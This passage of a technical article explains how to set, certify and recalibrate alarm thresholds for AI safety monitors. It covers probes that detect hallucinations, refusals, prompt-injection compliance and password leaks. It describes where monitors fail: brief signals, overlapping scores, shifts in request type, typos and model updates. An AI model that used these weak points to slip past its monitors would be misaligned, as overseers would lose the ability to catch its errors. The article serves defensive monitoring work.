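Some serious AI errors may produce only a brief signal. Itkin cites work by Snel and colleagues, who found that the first token of a hallucinated passage is much easier to detect than the later ones, with an AUROC of about 0.8 compared with about 0.5. A rule that requires several high scores in a row would then miss the hallucination, even though the false statement stays in the text. Such a rule could also miss an agent leaking a password in a single message. Raghav's probe scored each model call once, so a rule that required two high scores would have let the first leaking call through.

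### When an AI monitor can wait

How long a monitor can wait depends mainly on whether anyone can still undo the result when the alarm comes. An operator could use these rules as a starting point:

| What the model is doing | When to respond |
|---|---|
| Writing reasoning that nobody has acted on | Wait for the signal to persist |
| Writing text that a user sees as it appears | Hold back a short stretch of text, or accept that some errors will get through |
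| Changing something that it can restore, such as a file with a backup | Wait until the end of the step, before later steps build on the change |
| About to do something it can't undo, such as sending a message | Check before the action, however brief the signal |

Reasoning is the easiest case because the system can delete it. When the monitor built by Ettifouri and colleagues raises an alarm, the system removes the most recent tokens and has the model write them again. If the alarm keeps returning, the system also reminds the model to check its work. A false alarm wastes some computation and may delete a good line of reasoning. In tests on 100 problems, the system made outputs about 28% longer. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for a compressed version of the model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

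Holding back text also makes an error reversible, but it delays the display. At 50 tokens per second, a 25-token buffer adds half a second. That would cover the average delay of Itkin's faster detectors, but it would not help with the onsets they missed, which were the majority.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the model corrects a substantial share of its errors during the delay. Models recovered from only about one in ten of the wrong conclusions they reached on their own, so a monitor that waited for the final answer in those cases would delay about nine warranted alarms for each false alarm it avoided. Models may correct small slips in their working sooner, but nobody has measured how long this usually takes. Until someone does, an operator can record how long corrected errors last on their own tasks and choose a delay that covers, say, 80% of them. A delay that covered all of them would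 have to be as long as the slowest correction, which would leave persistent errors unanswered for too long.

The operator needs a separate, stricter rule for irreversible actions. In the CUSUM example, suppose the agent sends a message at the second step of the brief error. The total is then 0.8, which is too low to raise an alarm, and by the time the score falls at step 3, the message has already been sent. A second limit of 0.3, applied only immediately before irreversible actions, would trigger a check. Because most steps don't lead directly to an irreversible action, this would add far fewer false alarms than lowering the limit everywhere.

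The check can't rely on the current total alone. If the agent had made its mistake at steps 1 and 2 but sent the message at step 5, the total would already be back at zero, even if the message contained the mistake. The monitor could instead record the highest total since the last check. That would bring back some alarms on corrected errors, but the message would already be written, so a reviewer or a second model could check it for the mistake.

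## Testing the alarm rule on new data and in use

Every alarm rule contains numbers that an operator has to choose, such as a threshold, a set of layer weights or a delay. An operator who picks the values that look best on some data can't use the same data to measure how well the rule works. This is true even when the threshold is the only number chosen. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets with about 500 non-events each and a d′ of 2. For each, they chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the non-events raised an alarm. The true false-alarm rate was below 5% in only about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better. By chance, the high scores in a sample are lower than expected about as often as they are higher, and when they are lower, the threshold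 is set too low. A larger sample makes the error smaller but not much less frequent.

### Certifying a threshold

Tong and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold, chosen so that false alarms will probably stay within the budget. The operator collects the scores of m independent non-events that were not used to train the probe. If the alarm unit is a whole task, each task contributes only its highest score. In the simplest version, the threshold is the highest of the m scores, and the monitor fires only on scores above it.

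Let α be the false-alarm budget and δ the risk of exceeding it that the operator will accept. Now imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly a share α of all non-events would exceed. The operator's threshold is too low only if all m scores fall below the ideal one. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so

chance of exceeding the budget = (1 − α)^m

This chance must be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

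m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a budget of 5% and a confidence of 95% (δ = 0.05), the right side is 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 non-events. Smaller budgets need many more:

| False-alarm budget | Non-events needed for 90% confidence | For 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The minimum sample makes the threshold stricter than the budget requires. With 59 non-events, the true false-alarm rate averages only 1 in 60, or 1.7%. At a d′ of 2, the monitor would then catch roughly 45% of events, compared with 64% if it used the full 5%. With more cases, the operator can use a lower score as the threshold. The r-th highest score is too low only if fewer than r of the m scores lie above the ideal threshold, so

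chance of exceeding the budget = Σ (from j = 0 to r − 1) C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. With 100 non-events, the second-highest score qualifies for a 5% budget. With 372, the twelfth-highest does, and detection rises to about 56%.

A weaker guarantee needs less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds certified with high confidence to thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over many possible calibration samples. For a 5% budget, the guarantee on average needs only 19 non-events. But an operator calibrates once, and with 19 non-events the chance of exceeding the budget is 0.95^19, or 38%.

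Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on step-by-step solutions to maths problems and labelled each by its final answer. A solution with a corrected error therefore counted as a non-event, as it should when the target is a wrong answer. An operator who calibrates only on error-free runs can't tell how often the monitor will fire on transient errors. If 15% of non-events contain one, about 9 of the 59 calibration cases should contain one too. One of those 9 will probably have the highest score, and the threshold may be so high that the monitor catches few events.

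### Four monitors with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao used certified thresholds to test monitors in four settings. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that read only text, one that read activations and a joint monitor that combined them, and fixed all the thresholds before scoring the test cases. These are the results for the joint monitors, with the false-alarm rate on the test cases in brackets:

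| What the monitor predicts | Non-events for calibration | AUROC | Detection at a 5% budget | Detection at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

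Before looking at these detection rates, Gao had set a requirement of 80% at both budgets, and no monitor met it.

Activations were still useful in two settings. At the 5% budget, the text monitor caught 38% of the high-stakes requests, and the joint monitor caught 26 percentage points more. For refusals, the text monitor caught 61%, and the joint monitor caught 11 points more. The gains at the 10% budget were smaller, and the gain for high-stakes requests could be due to chance. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor caught 71% of refusals and the text monitor caught 62%, so the overlap doesn't explain the gain.

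The injection test used the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, with ten attempts at the same task in each case. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm, and an alarm on any unsafe one counted as a detection. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

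Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token, caught 20 of the 38 at the 10% budget, but it fired on 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, a false-alarm rate of 18.7%. The joint monitor caught 22, with a false-alarm rate of 20.0%. The text monitor had exactly the same results, so activations added nothing here.

Part of the gap between ranking and alarm performance comes from measuring them on different units. The AUROC of 0.92 is for single attempts, but the detection and false-alarm rates are for groups of ten, where each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. When Gao used only one attempt per case and set new thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm limit, compared with 2 of 38 before. The joint monitor still caught only 2 of the 14.

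AUROC can fall while a monitor becomes more useful. In the refusal setting, Gao trained a version of the activation monitor to rank cases well only where false-alarm rates are low. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This doesn't establish a better way to train probes, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results, and a similar version for the 5% budget cut detection from 72% to 57%.

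We can't infer from the study how often activation monitors fail in general. The settings aren't a random sample, and the injection test covers one type of attack and one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. That test also had 38 unsafe cases, below the planned minimum of 40. Gao had already seen earlier results on the same benchmarks for the high-stakes and refusal settings. None of the four tests separated transient errors from persistent ones.

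### Too few cases, overlapping scores or a shift

These monitors fell short for different reasons, and the reason determines what an operator should do about it.

The browser monitor had only 23 non-events, but certifying a 10% false-alarm budget takes 29. With 23, the lowest budget that can be certified is about 12%. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate was zero only because it was effectively switched off. More non-events would make it possible to set a threshold, but that threshold might not be useful.

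The refusal monitor had plenty of non-events, but its scores for refusals and other requests overlapped. Gao dropped the safety margin and set the threshold so that 5% of the calibration cases exceeded it, but the activation monitor's detection rate rose only from 72% to 75%. More calibration data would hardly help, so the operator needs a better probe or another source of information.

The injection monitors' scores also overlapped, but at the 10% budget a shift between calibration and testing affected them too. The main activation monitor's threshold was set with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would be at most 8.9%, but the rate in testing was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This bound applies only to new cases like the calibration cases, so adding more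 of the old data can't correct a shift, and the operator has to recalibrate on cases from actual use.

A probe's false-alarm rate can change greatly with the kind of request. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes on 28 data sets at a time to detect malicious prompts and tested them on a 29th, always with a threshold of 0.5. Their linear probe's false-alarm rate was 0.5% on one set of harmless instructions, 39% on another, and 99.6% on a set of harmless conversations in which an assistant used tools. Four other probe designs also flagged at least 97% of those conversations.

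An overall rate can hide such differences. In Gao's injection test, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% at the 5% budget, but both false alarms were in tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%. An operator who expects mostly Slack tasks should certify a threshold on those tasks alone, which again requires at least 59 non-events.

### A test with three groups of cases

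For a monitor whose target is a wrong final answer or action, a test should treat clean runs and transient errors as separate kinds of non-event:

1. Run the model on tasks like those it will get in use, with the alarm disconnected and without planting errors.
2. Label each case as clean, transient or persistent, without looking at the monitor's scores.
3. Divide the tasks into training, calibration and test sets, and keep all attempts at the same task in the same set.
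4. Choose the threshold on the non-events in the calibration set, with clean and transient cases in their natural proportion. Then fix the whole rule, including any weights or delays.
5. Score the test set once. Report the false-alarm rate for clean cases, the false-alarm rate for transient cases and the detection rate for persistent ones.

The proportions matter because the same monitor can look excellent or useless depending on the mix. Take the low threshold from the earlier illustrative example, at which the monitor fires on 1% of clean cases, 60% of transient errors and 90% of persistent errors:

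| Test set | Overall false-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean and 1,000 persistent | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 clean, 1,000 transient and 1,000 persistent | 30.5% | 60% |
| 8,450 clean, 1,500 transient and 50 persistent | 9.9% | 4% |

If only the last mix resembles actual use, the other two test sets give misleading overall results, even though the rates within each group are correct. Researchers can include extra transient or persistent errors to measure those rates more precisely, as long as they weight each group by its share in actual use before calculating the overall rate and precision.

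Extra cases will often be necessary, because if one task in 200 ends in a persistent error, 10,000 tasks yield only about 50. In the injection test, the main activation monitor detected 2 out of 38 cases at the 5% budget, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 0.6% to 18%.

### Labelling the cases

The UCSF study of heart-rhythm alarms is a good model for the labelling. For each of six alarm types, Drew and colleagues wrote down what would prove an alarm true or false. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was proved true if arterial pressure dropped to near zero at the same time. The labellers took a ten-week course on reading heart signals and a three-hour training session on the protocol, and met weekly to discuss cases.

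For the 300 alarms that had two labellers, Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is especially useful when most cases belong to one group, because chance agreement is then high. Two people who each called a random 95% of cases clean would agree about 90% of the time. The lead researcher settled the disagreements, and the team listed 15 alarms it couldn't classify as unclassified.

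Drew and colleagues also recorded how long each true episode of ventricular tachycardia lasted, separately from whether the alarm was right. An AI test should likewise record whether the internal state or reasoning step was wrong separately from whether the error reached the answer or action. For written reasoning, a labeller can find the wrong step and then check the final answer. Errors between layers leave no trace in the text, so they require the transplant measurement. The written rules should also cover awkward cases, such as a right answer that never depended on the wrong step. An alarm there needs no response, but labellers should note it separately because the model hasn't corrected anything.

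A test of an AI monitor would have to improve on the hospital protocol in two ways. The UCSF labellers looked only at alarms, so they couldn't count the dangerous rhythms that the monitor missed. They also knew that the monitor had fired, which might have influenced some judgments. A better test would give labellers both flagged and unflagged cases without telling them which were flagged.

### What to track once the monitor is running

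A pilot project in a 20-bed Texas intensive care unit shows why operators shouldn't judge a monitor by its alarm count. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016), Sowan, Gomez and colleagues report changing 17 default settings on the unit's heart monitors and training every nurse individually. Over the next ten weeks, the targeted alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day.

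The nurses' attitudes barely changed. Of the 24 who answered surveys both before and after, 23 said both times that unnecessary alarms disrupted care. The number who said such alarms reduce trust went from 21 to 22, and 8 reported frequent missed alarms both times. The number who agreed that unnecessary alarms were frequent fell from 24 to 18. The number who said the unit required them to document alarm settings rose from 11 to 18, and the number who said its devices had distinct sounds or displays rose from 8 to 15. These were the largest improvements, but the researchers counted only changes of at least eight nurses as meaningful. Half of the nurses still wanted more training on the monitors.

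Most of the reduction came from alarm types the team had switched off. Low-oxygen alarms stayed at about 10 per patient per day, although the monitors now averaged readings over ten seconds. The remaining alarms may therefore have been little more informative than before. The pilot had no comparison unit, and the nurses had moved to a new building with new monitors shortly before it began. The pilot also relied on opinions instead of measuring response times or the share of alarms that needed action, so it can't show whether care became safer.

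An operator of an AI monitor should track several things together:

| Measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Alarms per task and per reviewer | The monitor's log |
| Precision | Reviewers' verdicts, with a second opinion on a random sample |
| Response time and share of alarms never answered | Times recorded in the review queue, separately for alarms that needed a response |
| Missed events | Checks of tasks that raised no alarm, and reports from users |

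Missed errors are the hardest to measure. If an operator checks 299 random tasks that raised no alarm and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such tasks contain one. But if only 0.5% of all tasks contain a persistent error, even a monitor that never fires would meet that 1% limit. The operator can learn more by checking many tasks that scored just below the threshold and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Adding known errors to the review queue tests whether reviewers respond, but it doesn't show how often the monitor catches errors that the model makes on its own.

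The timing of alarms matters too. Along with detection and false-alarm rates, Schirmer and colleagues report how much of a solution the model had written when a correct alarm came. Their single-threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. On the maths problems, more complex monitors caught more of the wrong solutions but much later, so the detection rate alone would not have shown their main drawback. For an agent, the most useful measure of timing is the share of alarms that come before an action it can't undo.

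### When to recalibrate

A model update is the clearest reason to test again. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models and scored the same probes after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43–54%. Across all updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of tests of probes for personal information and 8% of tests of probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes.

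AUROC again understated how much the monitors had worsened. For probes that detect harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. An operator should therefore test every monitor again after fine-tuning. After quantisation, the operator should run at least a quick check, because a small change in AUROC doesn't rule out a shift in the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

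An operator can sometimes keep the old probe after a model update. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, the original probes recovered in all 111 tests that needed a repair. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or end up above 0.70. The operator would still need to certify a new threshold with non-events from the updated model.

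Small changes in the input can also move a monitor's operating point, even if the model stays the same. David and colleagues added about three small errors to each message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key or a missing full stop. The AUROC of their linear probe fell from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The 85.4% figure already assumes a new threshold set for the messages with typos, so recalibration can't restore the lost detection. False alarms could also rise under the old threshold, because the typos raised the scores of one in twenty harmless messages by about 0.19 or more.

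The probe was so sensitive to typos because it read a single token at the end of the message, close to most of them. In the three models that David and colleagues examined, a typo rotated the activation vector at its own token by 43–56 degrees on average, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. They therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and retrained the probe to read the end of that text. Detection with typos rose to 98.7%. Probes that read the whole message also performed well with a few typos, but one that averaged over all tokens lost 17 points when every second word contained a typo. The typos were a stress test, so the losses with real users may be smaller.

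Operators should also recalibrate when they change the probe, the rule that combines its scores or the alarm unit, and when the system starts to receive a new kind of task. They can look for other shifts without labels by tracking the total number of alarms. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and real events are very rare, 10,000 tasks should produce about 100 alarms, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 130. Operators should also look into a sudden fall, because the monitor may have started to miss events. They should count alarms separately for each type of task, since a rise in one type can cancel a fall in another.

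Each new certificate has its own chance of being wrong. An operator who certifies a threshold every month at 95% confidence, with fresh data each time, has up to a 46% chance of exceeding the budget in at least one month of the year. A higher confidence level reduces this risk but requires more non-events. For a 5% budget, 99% confidence requires 90 non-events, compared with 59 at 95% confidence.
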